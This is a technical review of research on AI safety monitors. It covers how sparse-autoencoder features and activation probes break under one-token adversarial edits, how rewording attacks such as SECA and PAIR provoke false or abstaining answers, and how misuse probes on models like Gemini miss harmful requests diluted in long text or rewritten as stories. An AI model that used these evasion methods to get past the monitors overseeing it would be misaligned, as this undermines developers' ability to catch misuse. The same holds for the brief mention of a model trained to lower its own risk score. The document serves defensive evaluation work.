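|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | +2.3 points | +0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business headline | +1.8 | +0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive remark | +4.5 | +1.5 | +2.3 |
| About the arts | +1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

With 600 texts, differences of a point or two could be chance. The broad property was therefore still readable from the activations after the attack, even though the list of active features had changed almost completely. This means most of the fragility is in how the SAE converts activations into features. Li and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the altered texts, and the summaries rarely mentioned the inserted token.

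The researchers chose the altered tokens to change the SAE reading, and nobody tried to change the probe's score, so their results don't show that probes are robust. A fair comparison would let an attacker change one token to alter the probe's score. Kramár and colleagues' story rewrites already showed that a change that suits the attacker can defeat a probe.

The comparison is also uneven because the probe makes one broad classification, whereas the overlap depends on exactly which features appear in a long list. A text can lose most of its detailed features and still be recognisably about business. If a developer uses an SAE to make the same broad classification, for instance by training a classifier on its features, that classifier might be much more robust than the overlap suggests. A developer should therefore test attacks against the score that will trigger the alarm.

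### What ordinary rewording does

Features can also change without an attacker. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini produce 50 versions of each text with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, feature overlap with the original fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model and SAE, but none of the individual features tested switched on or off. A monitor that relies on one strongly active feature would therefore probably still work after an ordinary synonym replacement, but not if an attacker chose the word. Either kind of change would disrupt a monitor that compares whole sets of features.

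The synonym test also gives a baseline for judging the attacks. When a text was altered to resemble an unrelated one, the overlap between their features was only about 15 percentage points lower than the overlap between a text and its own synonym version. Someone comparing the two lists of features would find it hard to tell whether one text was a rewording of the other or had been altered to resemble it.

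One cause is how SAEs decide which features count as active. A TopK SAE, the type that Li and colleagues used for Llama, keeps only the k features with the highest scores. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a feature that is active in a text stays active in a paraphrase. Of the feature readings closest to the cutoff, 94.1% disappeared, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One rare feature ranked 128th, the last place the SAE kept, and fell to 155th after a paraphrase.

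Huang and colleagues raised k, the number of features active at once, from 32 to 128 in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for GPT-2. The share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5% to 49.7%, even though the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately. Common features remained comparatively stable. Concepts that matter for misuse are probably rare in ordinary text, so a developer who chooses an SAE for its reconstruction quality may get one that detects misuse less reliably.

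Adding information can also remove features. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put one to five compatible adjectives before a noun, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20–60% of the noun's active features switched off, so the phrase's features were not simply the noun's plus the adjectives'. Some loss is unavoidable in a TopK SAE because it has a fixed number of active features and new ones replace old ones, but the loss also occurred in SAEs without that limit.

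Bolik and colleagues think interference alone is unlikely to explain losses this large. In the middle layers of the small Gemma model they studied most closely, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used the information. The overlapping directions in the example above are a good explanation of how a feature can respond without its concept, but they probably account for only part of what Li and colleagues observed.

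In tests on 1,000 prompts, *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that changing the context or the text wrapped around a prompt altered the set of active features more than either of two kinds of local edit did. A monitor that still works when one token changes may therefore fail when a customer pastes the same request into a long document.

Before testing any attack, an assessor can measure how consistently a feature activates across ordinary texts with similar content. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes collecting 15 texts that activate a feature, having a language model write similar ones, and counting how many of the new texts activate it. People have to check that the new texts contain the concept, because a feature will look unreliable if it doesn't activate on texts that lack it.

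### Whether a small edit keeps the meaning

The case against SAEs depends on the altered text still meaning the same thing. If the meaning has changed, the reading ought to change as well. Li and colleagues assume that meaning changes in proportion to the number of edited tokens, within limits:

L₁ × edits ≤ change in meaning ≤ L₂ × edits

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. Both halves have obvious exceptions. A single "not" can reverse a sentence, so L₂ would have to be large, and then the formula no longer guarantees that a small edit is a small change. A perfect synonym is one edit with no change in meaning, which the left half rules out, although the synonym test relies on exactly such edits. As a rule of thumb the assumption is reasonable, but it cannot settle individual cases.

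In one published example, researchers added the name of a software library to the end of a harmful request. The request remained clear, but its overlap with the original fell to 20.2%. In another, the headline "Colgate to cut workforce" became "Colgate mycelium cut workforce", which is barely grammatical. A third attack changed "Federated sales decline in August" to "Federated defenses decline in August" and raised its overlap with a sports headline from 27.1% to 61.3%. Part of that increase may reflect the new word's meaning, since "defenses" is also a sports term.

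Human judges could resolve this by rating whether each altered text keeps its meaning, and only texts that do would count as successes. For a misuse monitor, the model must also still give the harmful answer. The feature readings, probes and summaries in this study don't establish that it does, so the study's success rates don't measure how often misuse would succeed.

### Attacks on other models, and the prospects for a repair

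Li and colleagues also tried texts altered for one model on another, which indicates how well an attacker might do without the target's weights and SAE. The attacks were noticeably weaker but still changed the readings. The researchers could compare only whole sets of features, because a given feature in one model has no exact counterpart in another. The synonym test provides a baseline for these results. If a harmless synonym removes about 30% of the overlap, a transferred attack has to remove clearly more to count as a success. The drop in strength suggests that keeping a model and its SAE private gives some protection from this kind of attack, but it doesn't show how much.

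Li and colleagues suggest that SAEs could still be useful if developers removed noise from the readings and used attacks like theirs to find and discard fragile features. The evidence that SAEs can be made more robust is mixed so far. Huang and colleagues changed the training of their SAEs so that features active in a text would keep their rank in a paraphrase. On texts they had not used to develop the method, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase rose from 46.7% to 55.5% in GPT-2 and by 1.7 percentage points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but fell by 0.8 points in Gemma-2-9B.

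Those tests used ordinary paraphrases, which are easier to withstand than words an attacker has chosen. Filtering is limited in a similar way, because features that survive one set of attacks may fail against others, and an adaptive attacker would target the features the developer kept. The developer therefore has to test the filtered set again, against an attacker who knows which features it contains.

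## Judging whether hallucination-risk signals help an attacker cause false answers

A hallucination-risk score estimates whether an answer is false, often before the model has finished writing it. An accurate score would help users decide which answers to check. An attacker could use the same score to find questions the model is likely to get wrong, or to pick the false answer with the lowest risk score. Researchers have built detectors that produce such scores and, separately, methods for provoking false answers. They have rarely given an attacker the scores and measured how much they help, so an assessor has to estimate the added risk from indirect evidence.

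### Scrambled inputs and extra features

In their abstract, Suresh and colleagues describe their findings as "opening the attack surface for potential adversarial attacks". The first finding concerns inputs with little or no meaning. The researchers trained SAEs on an image model's response to noise. They also shuffled ordinary text and counted the features it activated in Pythia-160m, a small open language model with twelve layers. At layer 9, ordinary text activated 67.6 features on average, while text shuffled word by word activated 149.0. Shuffling the text in 30-word chunks, with the order kept within each chunk, raised the count only to 71.4.

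The effect was strongest in the middle and later layers. At layer 3, shuffling single words slightly lowered the count. In the image model, cutting pictures into small squares and shuffling the squares raised the count at layer 6 by about 4%, from 966 to 1,004.

The researchers conclude that transformers impose learned concepts on confusing inputs, which they call "conceptual wandering". But they trained the sparse autoencoder (SAE) on ordinary text, so it may need more features to reconstruct activations unlike those in its training data. Repeating the feature count with an SAE trained on shuffled text would help separate the two explanations. The noise experiment is also ambiguous. Two SAEs trained on noise from different random starting points shared 35% of their concepts in the first three layers, but only 14% in layers 5 and 6. The researchers take this as a sign that the model explores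 more possibilities in those later layers, but it could also mean that the concepts an SAE finds there depend heavily on where its training started.

The only evidence linking more active features to more errors comes from the image model. The number of active features at layer 6 predicted whether that model would mislabel a picture, with an AUC of 64.8%. The AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen error higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so guessing gives 50%. The researchers did not measure whether shuffled text makes a language model hallucinate more, and an attacker could test this with only text access.

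### Predicting unfaithful summaries

The second finding, on ordinary articles, is more relevant to a risk score. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma 2B-IT, a small Google model trained to follow instructions, summarise 1,006 articles from a public hallucination test. Another model, HHEM-2.1, scored each summary against its article from 0 (faithful) to 1 (hallucinated). The score measures agreement with the article rather than truth, so a summary that accurately repeats a false article counts as faithful.

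The researchers recorded the highest strength that each of 16,384 SAE features reached as Gemma processed each article. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the summary's score from those strengths. Because the formula used only the article, it could predict the score before Gemma started writing the summary.

On articles not used for fitting, the features at layer 11 gave an R² of 0.271, so the squared prediction error was 27.1% lower than from always guessing the average score. The typical error was only about 15% lower. The researchers also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median, and were right 73.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. At that rate, the formula would misclassify about 270 of the 1,006 articles. At layer 18, the model's last, the features did not predict the score better than chance.

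The features therefore carry some information about hallucination risk, but not much for judging individual summaries. It is also unclear what the formula detects. Articles that are long or dense with names and figures may be harder to summarise, and the features would reflect that. The researchers did not compare their formula with one that used only an article's length and subject, which an attacker could see without internal access.

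They did compare it with other detectors on question-answering tests:

| Test | Best SAE formula (AUC) | Comparing several sampled answers (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 70.8% | 68.9% |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 53.9% | 66.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 58–60%, depending on the measure | 47–53% |

The method in the right-hand column needs no internal access. It measures how similar a model's answers are when someone asks the same question repeatedly. It did about as well as the feature-based method on TriviaQA and clearly better on CoQA, while neither was of much use on TruthfulQA. Anyone who can query a model several times can therefore already get a rough hallucination-risk signal. Exposing a feature-based score would save an attacker some queries, but these results give little reason to expect it to help more than that.

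### Suppressing ten features

To test whether the features contribute to hallucination, Suresh and colleagues set the ten most influential features in the layer 11 formula to zero while Gemma produced the summaries. They report that the mean score fell from 0.91 to 0.72 among the 252 summaries with the worst scores, a quarter of the total.

Part of this drop, and possibly most of it, could be regression to the mean. A group chosen for extreme scores will usually score closer to the average when measured again, because some of its members were there by bad luck. In the simplest case,

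expected new score = average + r × (old score − average)

where r is the correlation between the scores of two different summaries of the same article. Suppose the average over all articles were 0.4 and r were 0.6, both invented numbers. The worst quarter would then have an expected new score of 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.91 − 0.4) = 0.71, almost exactly what the researchers measured, even if suppression did nothing specific to hallucination.

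Gemma always chose its most likely next token, so running it again without changes would have produced the same summaries. But any disturbance that changes a summary also gives it a new score. The natural control is to suppress ten other features of similar strength in the same articles, but the appendix that describes the experiment doesn't report one. The researchers also give no scores for the other three quarters of the summaries, and suppression may have made some of those worse.

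One published example shows that the hallucination score also penalises vagueness. Gemma summarised an article about a teenager with a rare blood cancer as a remark on staying positive in adversity. With the ten features suppressed, it named the illness and described his social media following, and the score fell by 0.74. The second summary is better, but the first was more vague than false.

Suresh and colleagues did not run an attack. They write in their impact statement that others could use the techniques for harm, but that the paper contains no immediately usable recipe for doing so. A test of the abstract's claim would start with articles that Gemma summarises faithfully. It would then compare how well attackers with and without access to the features can reword those articles to make the summaries unfaithful.

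### Features that favour a wrong answer

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, look for hallucination features in a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, using a public SAE with 131,072 features, of which about 30 are active at once. They average the feature readings of factual examples and measure how far any other reading is from that average:

energy = ‖feature reading − average reading of factual examples‖²

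Energy, a term borrowed from physics, is an ordinary squared distance here. In early layers, hallucinated and factual examples had almost the same energy. The gap grew in the middle layers and rose sharply in the late ones. Chen and colleagues call this a phase transition and concentrate on the layers from the start of steady growth to the peak. However, activations often get larger from one layer to the next, which would also increase squared distances. Dividing each layer's distances by the typical size of its activations would show how much of the rise remains.

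Within these layers, they calculate how much each feature favours a wrong token over the correct one:

contribution = strength × direction · (output row of the wrong token − output row of the correct token)

The output rows come from the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. Suppose a feature has strength 2, and its direction has a dot product of 0.5 with the wrong token's row and 0.2 with the correct token's row. Its contribution is 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.6. Ignoring the final rescaling, this multiplies the odds of the wrong token against the correct one by about 1.8. The researchers keep the 100 features with the largest contributions and train a probe on them. The formula covers only a feature's direct effect on the output, not its effect through later layers, so a high contribution does not by itself prove that the feature causes the error.

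Chen and colleagues found the largest gap in late layers, whereas Suresh and colleagues could predict nothing from the last layer. These results are compatible because Chen and colleagues examined a prompt together with a candidate answer, while Suresh and colleagues examined only an article, before the model answered. A developer therefore can't assume that hallucination has one fixed location in a model.

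Chen and colleagues report that their detector outperforms earlier ones on two sets of questions, but how they find the features matters more to an attacker. Finding the features requires the model's weights, the correct answer and a particular wrong answer. An attacker with all three can calculate the probability of the wrong answer directly and use it to guide the attack, so the features would probably add little.

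### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

Whether a model declines to answer may depend partly on internal features that indicate whether it recognises a name, such as that of an athlete or a film. In their 2024 paper *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues used SAEs to find such features in Gemma 2. The chat version of the model declined questions about names it knew when they strengthened the features for unknown names, and it invented details about unknown names instead of declining when they strengthened the features for known ones.

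Anthropic's 2025 circuit studies, among them *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for declining are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. As a made-up example, suppose the default tendency to decline is 3 and the strength of name recognition is subtracted from it. The model declines if the result is above zero.

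| Name in the question | Recognition | Total | Does the model know the facts? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous athlete | 5 | −2 | yes | True answer |
| Unknown person | 0 | 3 | no | Declines |
| Familiar researcher, question about their papers | 4 | −1 | no | Invented answer |

The last row matches one of Anthropic's examples. A user asked the model for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Recognition of his name had overridden the model's tendency to decline, even though it could not recall the answer.

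The opposite error is also possible. If something lowers the model's recognition of the athlete to 2, the total becomes 1 and the model declines a question it could have answered. This forced abstention deprives users of true information and may make a service useless to them, but it doesn't make them believe anything false.

In these experiments, the researchers changed activations directly, which an ordinary customer can't do. But a customer can guess that a question about an obscure detail of a famous person's life might produce a false answer, and can check by asking it. A dashboard with known-name features would show which less obvious names the model recognises. An attacker might then need fewer guesses, but nobody has measured how many fewer.

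### Rewording a question until the answer is wrong

Two studies ran attacks that raise the rate of false or unsupported answers. *SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for natural rewordings of multiple-choice questions. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?". One language model proposed rewordings, and another checked that their meaning had not changed. The attacker could see the probability of each answer letter and used it to choose among the rewordings.

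The 347 questions came from 16 subjects in MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. All seven target models gave the correct letter the highest probability on every question. An attack succeeded if, at least once in 30 tries, the model chose a wrong letter and then gave an explanation that another model judged false or unfaithful to the question. The researchers compared their method with GCG, an older attack that uses the model's weights to choose individual tokens and often produces gibberish.

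| Model | Original questions | SECA | Increase | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48.2% | 80.3% | 32.1 points | 6.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 63.5% | 81.2% | 17.7 points | 9.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 26.7 points | 0.6% |

On two commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original questions caused false answers less than 10% of the time in most subjects, and SECA's rewordings raised this rate by at least 20 percentage points in most of them. The rewordings were less effective in subjects that mainly test recall, such as law and philosophy, than in subjects that require reasoning. Successful rewordings tended to be longer than the originals and use more varied vocabulary.

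The first column shows how often 30 tries produce a wrong answer without any attack. If every question had the same chance of going wrong on each try, the 48.2% rate would correspond to only 2.2% per try. Reporting SECA's 80.3% without the 48.2% would therefore greatly exaggerate the attack's effect.

Some rewordings probably changed the meaning. Liang and colleagues had two people review the meaning checker's decisions, and they agreed with only 77% and 68% of its approvals. The same checker both filtered the rewordings and measured how many had changed meaning, so the reported rate of zero could not reveal its mistakes.

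The study shows that attackers with access to probabilities can find harmful rewordings. It didn't test the same search without probabilities, so it doesn't show what the probabilities contributed.

### Whether access to probabilities made the difference

*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) comes closer to that comparison. It extends SECA to models that answer questions from a supplied document. The attacker could reword the question but not change the document. An attack succeeded if the model answered the original question faithfully but gave an unfaithful answer to a reworded version with the same meaning. On one dataset, GPT-5-mini's share of faithful answers fell from 72% to 22%.

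The experiments on five small open models tested PAIR and a version of SECA that uses token probabilities. In PAIR, one language model rewrites the question and another judges the target's answers, so the attacker needs only text. The experiments on five closed models compared PAIR with a version of SECA that also needs only text. The table shows each attack's success rate, averaged equally over the 15 combinations of three datasets and five models.

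| Attack | Target models | What the attacker saw | Success | Share of successes that were abstentions | Success without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Open | Text | 20.7% | 44.3% | about 12% |
| SECA | Open | Probabilities | 34.5% | 56.4% | about 15% |
| PAIR | Closed | Text | 26.9% | 23.4% | about 21% |
| SECA | Closed | Text | 35.1% | 22.7% | about 27% |

On the open models, attackers with probabilities had a success rate almost 14 points higher. They did better in 14 of the 15 combinations and tied in the other. But the two groups also used different search methods, and a good part of the gap may come from that difference. On the closed models, where neither attack used probabilities, replacing PAIR with SECA raised the success rate by about 8 points. Because the open and closed models differ, subtracting 8 from 14 doesn't give the added risk from exposing probabilities.

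The groups also made different numbers of attempts. With the settings that Sharma and colleagues list, PAIR could try 50 rewordings per question, while SECA with probabilities could try about 300 before it reached its limit. This comparison therefore doesn't measure added risk properly, because that requires comparing attackers who use the same resources.

The result is weaker still because more than half of the successes by attackers who had the model's probabilities were abstentions, meaning answers in which the model declined, hedged or claimed to lack information. These attackers had selected rewordings that made the phrase "Unable to answer" more likely. Excluding abstentions reduces their advantage on the open models from 14 points to about 3 or 4. The estimate is rough because Sharma and colleagues report the share of abstentions only for each method as a whole, and because an abstention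 could also contain another error. The test mostly measured how well probabilities help an attacker force abstention. An attacker who used them to favour a particular false answer, as Liang and colleagues did, might gain more.

Settling the question would require running both versions of SECA on the same model, with the same goal and the same number of attempts. Sharma and colleagues ran one version only on open models and the other only on closed ones. Their results still show that an attacker can cause many failures without probabilities, and that more access does not guarantee more success. GCG, which had access to the weights, had an average success rate of only about 11% on the open models, roughly half that of text-only PAIR. This seems to be mainly because token-by-token changes rarely preserve the prompt's meaning. In a separate test with two of the models, the meaning check rejected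 between 60% and 100% of GCG's initial successes.

### What counted as a false answer

The success rates also depend on what Sharma and colleagues counted as a failure. They were highest on FaithEval, a dataset whose documents contain deliberate falsehoods. A model fails this test if it doesn't repeat what the document says, even if its answer is true. In one example, the document describes a facial tumour disease of Tasmanian devils as non-infectious. After the attack, MiniMax M2.1 correctly called it a transmissible cancer, which counted as a hallucination. This is a real failure for a company that wants answers based strictly on its own documents, but it is not evidence that the attack made the model say something false about the world.

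In another example, the meaning check was probably too lenient. "Who are the competitors of Hercules Capital?" became "Which companies compete with Hercules Capital and belong to the same industry?". The document lists types of competitors, such as banks and private equity funds, and the model had given these in answer to the original question. The rewording asks for companies and requires them to be in the same industry, so "Unable to answer based on given passages" is a fairly reasonable response.

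Two people reviewed 150 examples. One agreed with 82% of the rewordings that the automated check had approved, and the other agreed with 89%. Agreement was somewhat higher on whether an answer was a hallucination. Errors at this level don't overturn the main finding, but they are large compared with a difference of 3 or 4 points between attackers with and without probabilities.

### False reassurance

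Neither study tested whether attackers could use an exposed risk score to make a false answer look safe, which may be their most natural use for it. A misleadingly low risk score leaves the user worse off than no score, because it gives them a reason not to check the answer.

Attackers who can see a hallucination-risk score could get more false answers past the detector without increasing the total number of false answers, so counting false answers would not reveal the change. In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are false. Its detector flags 80 of those, and the other 20 reach users without a warning. Attackers then use the score to reword their questions until the detector flags only 50. The model still gives 100 false answers, but 50 of them now reach users without a warning.

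Forced abstentions should be counted separately from false answers. In the same example, the model gives 900 true answers. If the detector flags 45 of them in normal use and 200 under attack, users lose another 155 true answers, although the number of false answers has not changed. Sharma and colleagues' main results combine forced abstentions and false answers into a single "hallucination success rate", so a developer cannot tell from that rate whether to worry about misinformation or about a service that stops working.

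An attacker could plausibly make a false answer look safe if the risk score is based on SAE features, since changing one token can switch such features off. But a rewording that lowers the score might also correct the answer, in which case the attack has failed. How often attackers can lower the score while keeping the answer false is unknown and has to be tested directly. False answers can also get low scores without an attacker if a developer trains a model to lower its own risk score.

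### Changing activations directly

Yocam and colleagues did attack hallucination readings, but with a much more powerful attacker. They gave each of four open models questions with a correct or hallucinated answer already attached, and trained a probe on the last token's activation to distinguish correct answers from hallucinated ones. They split 300 TruthfulQA and 300 HaluEval examples among the attacker, the defender and the evaluation.

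| Model | Probe AUC | Entries shared by the attacker's and defender's top 50 | Shared entries expected by chance | Attack effect removed by one pass of the defence | By repeated passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 75.4% | 18 | 3.3 | 8% | 69% |
| Phi-3-mini | 88.8% | 7 | 0.8 | 8% | 37% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89.8% | 13 | 0.6 | 4% | 13% |
| Mistral-7B | 90.5% | 18 | 0.6 | 8% | 34% |

The probes worked best about halfway through each model. Reading the last token beat averaging over all tokens by 24 points in Phi-3-mini and by 4 to 13 points in the other models. These AUCs are much higher than those Suresh and colleagues obtained on TruthfulQA, but the task was easier because the probes classified an answer already in the prompt, whereas Suresh and colleagues predicted errors in an answer the model had not yet written.

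In Yocam and colleagues' attack, the attacker intervened while the model was running and increased the 50 activation entries that the attacker's own probe most associated with hallucination. They measured the effect as a change in that probe's readings, but do not report how often the attack made a model give a false answer. Their separate multiple-choice test could not have shown much, because the models scored 24–28% and chance is 25%.

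Someone who can change a model's activations while it runs can usually also replace its answer. Yocam and colleagues consider compromised servers and dishonest companies that host models. These are real threats, but a hallucination probe adds little to what such attackers can already do. The study doesn't show that anyone can write an input that produces the same change in the activations.

The comparison of the two probes is more useful to a defender. Their top 50 entries overlap far more than chance would predict, although a defence covering only its own 50 would still miss most of the attacker's. An activation in OPT-125M has 768 entries, so two random lists of 50 would share about 50 × 50 / 768 = 3.3, and the two probes shared 18. In Mistral-7B, whose activations have 4,096 entries, 18 shared entries is about 30 times the number expected by chance. Some of this overlap may only reflect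 a few entries that vary much more than others and get large weights in any probe. Even so, the overlap is another reason not to rely on keeping a probe secret.

When the defender's probe flags a likely hallucination, the defence lowers the defender's 50 entries, and it lowers them further the more confident the probe is. One pass removed no more than about 8% of the attack's effect on the attacker's probe. Yocam and colleagues then repeated the process, each time choosing the entries that still seemed unusually high, and removed between 13% and 69%. They first used the defender's probe to decide when to stop, but this ended the process too early, so they used the attacker's probe instead. A real defender would not have that probe, so the results for repeated passes are probably too optimistic. The side effects were small. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text,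 rose by at most 3.3%, and scores on 100 general-knowledge questions changed by no more than 3 points.

In other tests, reported in *CORVUS* (2026), researchers defeated detectors that read internal signals by altering the model itself.

### Designing the missing test

An assessor can measure the added risk by giving several groups of attackers the same model, questions, search method and number of attempts, and varying only what they see. One group would see only text, and the others would also see a flag, a risk score, token probabilities or feature readings. The text-only group should be free to ask each question several times, because comparing the answers already gives a rough risk signal. For each group, the assessor would count false answers, false answers that receive a low risk score, and true answers that the model or the detector withholds. People should check a sample of the attackers'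 reworded questions for changes in meaning.

Such a test needs more questions than the published studies used. An assessor would need about 2,000 questions per group to reliably distinguish a success rate of 15% from one of 12%, or fewer if every group attacked the same questions. Sharma and colleagues used 100 per dataset. A test of that size can detect a signal that raises an attacker's success rate from 20% to 40%, but it will usually miss an increase of a few percentage points.

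## Choosing an activation probe as a misuse monitor

A developer that wants to stop people from using its model for cyberattacks or weapons has to check a huge number of requests, nearly all of them harmless. An activation probe can check them with little extra computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Its performance depends heavily on its design, and even the best published designs miss many attacks rewritten to avoid detection.

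### Why developers use probes

The main alternative is a second language model that reads each conversation and judges it. The cost formula in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) comes down to

cost = price per token read × tokens read + price per token written × tokens written

Prices vary roughly tenfold between small and large models. The number of tokens read depends on how the developer sets up the monitor. In a conversation of ten 1,000-token messages, a monitor that reads each message once reads 10,000 tokens. One that rereads the conversation after every message reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, unless it can reuse earlier calculations.

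Kramár and colleagues note that a monitor as capable as the main model could double the cost of each request. They put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth that of a language-model classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) gives a similar estimate: a linear probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

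Developers can also run many small classifiers at once. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) presents classifiers that each combine an average of 3.8 SAE features in a readable logical rule. A model-serving program kept 97–98% of its normal speed while running 1,000 of them. But their average accuracy over 24 tasks was only 80.49%, and Li and colleagues' one-token attacks suggest that rules with so few features could be easy to defeat.

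### Which developers say they run probes

Google runs probes on Gemini, and Anthropic runs them on Claude. Anthropic said when it released Claude Opus 4.6 that it had developed six new cybersecurity probes to track different kinds of misuse. Fortune (2026) reported that these probes monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates responses. Cunningham and colleagues describe another system that uses a probe to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5.

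Most of the evidence about probes on newer Claude models is second-hand. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three categories of cyber misuse that probes monitor. NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, writes that a probe screens all traffic to Claude Opus 5 and passes suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 refers only to "classifiers", which could be probes or separate models.

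OpenAI has described a similar two-stage system for biology. Its first stage is a fast classifier that checks the topic, but this classifier may not be a probe. Other developers may run probes without announcing it.

### Which layers and which text to read

Kramár and colleagues used activations from a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cunningham and colleagues joined the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 into one vector, and their probe got worse as they used fewer layers. The Gemini probes might also have improved with more layers, but Kramár and colleagues did not test this.

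Reading activations from more layers takes little extra compute once the probe is running. During training, it multiplies the amount of data to store, so Cunningham and colleagues recomputed activations instead of storing them. Kramár and colleagues saved theirs to disk, which made it faster to try new probe designs, but a developer who does this has to protect the stored activations.

The developer must also decide whether to monitor only prompts or both prompts and answers. Kramár and colleagues studied only prompts. Cunningham and colleagues check the conversation continuously while the model writes, because attackers had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or getting the model to answer in coded language. A split request often becomes recognisable as harmful once the model starts to put the pieces together.

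Monitoring answers complicates training. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin identically, ordinary training pushes the estimated chance of harm in the shared beginning towards 50%, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each position by

weight at position t = exp(zₜ/τ) / sum of exp(z/τ) over all positions

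where z is the probe's score averaged over 16 tokens and τ is a constant, which they set to 1. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, the last gets about 99% of the weight. In a harmful exchange, the harmless beginning then has almost no effect on training. In a harmless exchange, a single confident false alarm is very costly. This matches how the monitor works in practice, since one alarm stops the answer.

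### How a harmful passage gets lost in a long text

A probe produces a score for every token, and the developer has to combine these into one score for the whole text. Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores +5, each ordinary token scores −1, and the monitor raises an alarm if the combined score is above 0. The table compares three ways of combining the scores.

| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens |
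|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 10 of them harmful | +2 | +5 | +5 |
| 1,000 tokens, 10 of them harmful | −0.94 | +5 | +5 |
| 1,000 harmless tokens, one of which scores +5 by mistake | −0.99 | +5 | −0.4 |

Averaging catches the harmful passage in the short text but not in the long one, where 990 ordinary tokens outweigh it. An attacker could exploit this by adding harmless text. Taking the highest token score solves that problem but raises a false alarm on the third text. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens and then taking the highest average classifies all three texts correctly.

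The highest-token method is more likely to raise a false alarm on longer texts. If one harmless token in a million scored too high, a text of 1,000 tokens would have a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, the chance would be about 59%.

Anthropic researchers proposed a compromise in 2025. At each token, they average the new score with the previous running average. The final score is the highest value the running average reaches. The newest token gets half the weight, so one high-scoring token can still trigger an alarm. In the example, it would raise the running average from −1 to 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1) = +2.

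An attention probe learns which tokens matter. It computes

score = sum of exp(q·x) × (v·x) / sum of exp(q·x)

where x is a token's activation, v gives its score and q determines its weight. Designs with several "heads" use several pairs of q and v and add the results. A developer can update the two sums as each token arrives, so the cost grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

Attention delays the dilution but doesn't prevent it. Suppose the probe gives each harmful token 40 times the weight of an ordinary one. In the 1,000-token text, the score is (10 × 40 × 5 − 990) / (400 + 990) = +0.73, which raises an alarm. In a 100,000-token text containing the same passage, the score falls to about −0.98.

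### The Gemini tests

Kramár and colleagues trained their main probes on 3,175 examples, none of them long. They tested them on several kinds of text that differed from the training data:

- ordinary coding requests, both short and long
- harmless security questions, alone or in longer conversations
- short attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled, and conversations that became malicious over several turns
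- attack requests hidden in very large amounts of code
- attacks altered with published jailbreaks or rewritten as stories.

The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end, or just before the last code repository.

To choose a threshold, the researchers weighted the error rate on ordinary prompts at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on security questions at 2. They chose it on separate data with no long texts or jailbreaks, so the results also show how well a threshold works on unfamiliar traffic.

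| Monitor | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% | 14.15% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| Attention probe trained on long texts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
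| Highest token for each of 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The selected probe takes an attention-weighted average over each set of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. It missed 3.03% of long attacks, whereas the averaging linear probe missed 99.13%. The ordinary attention probe also missed most of the long attacks. A probe that used only the highest-scoring token caught them all but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

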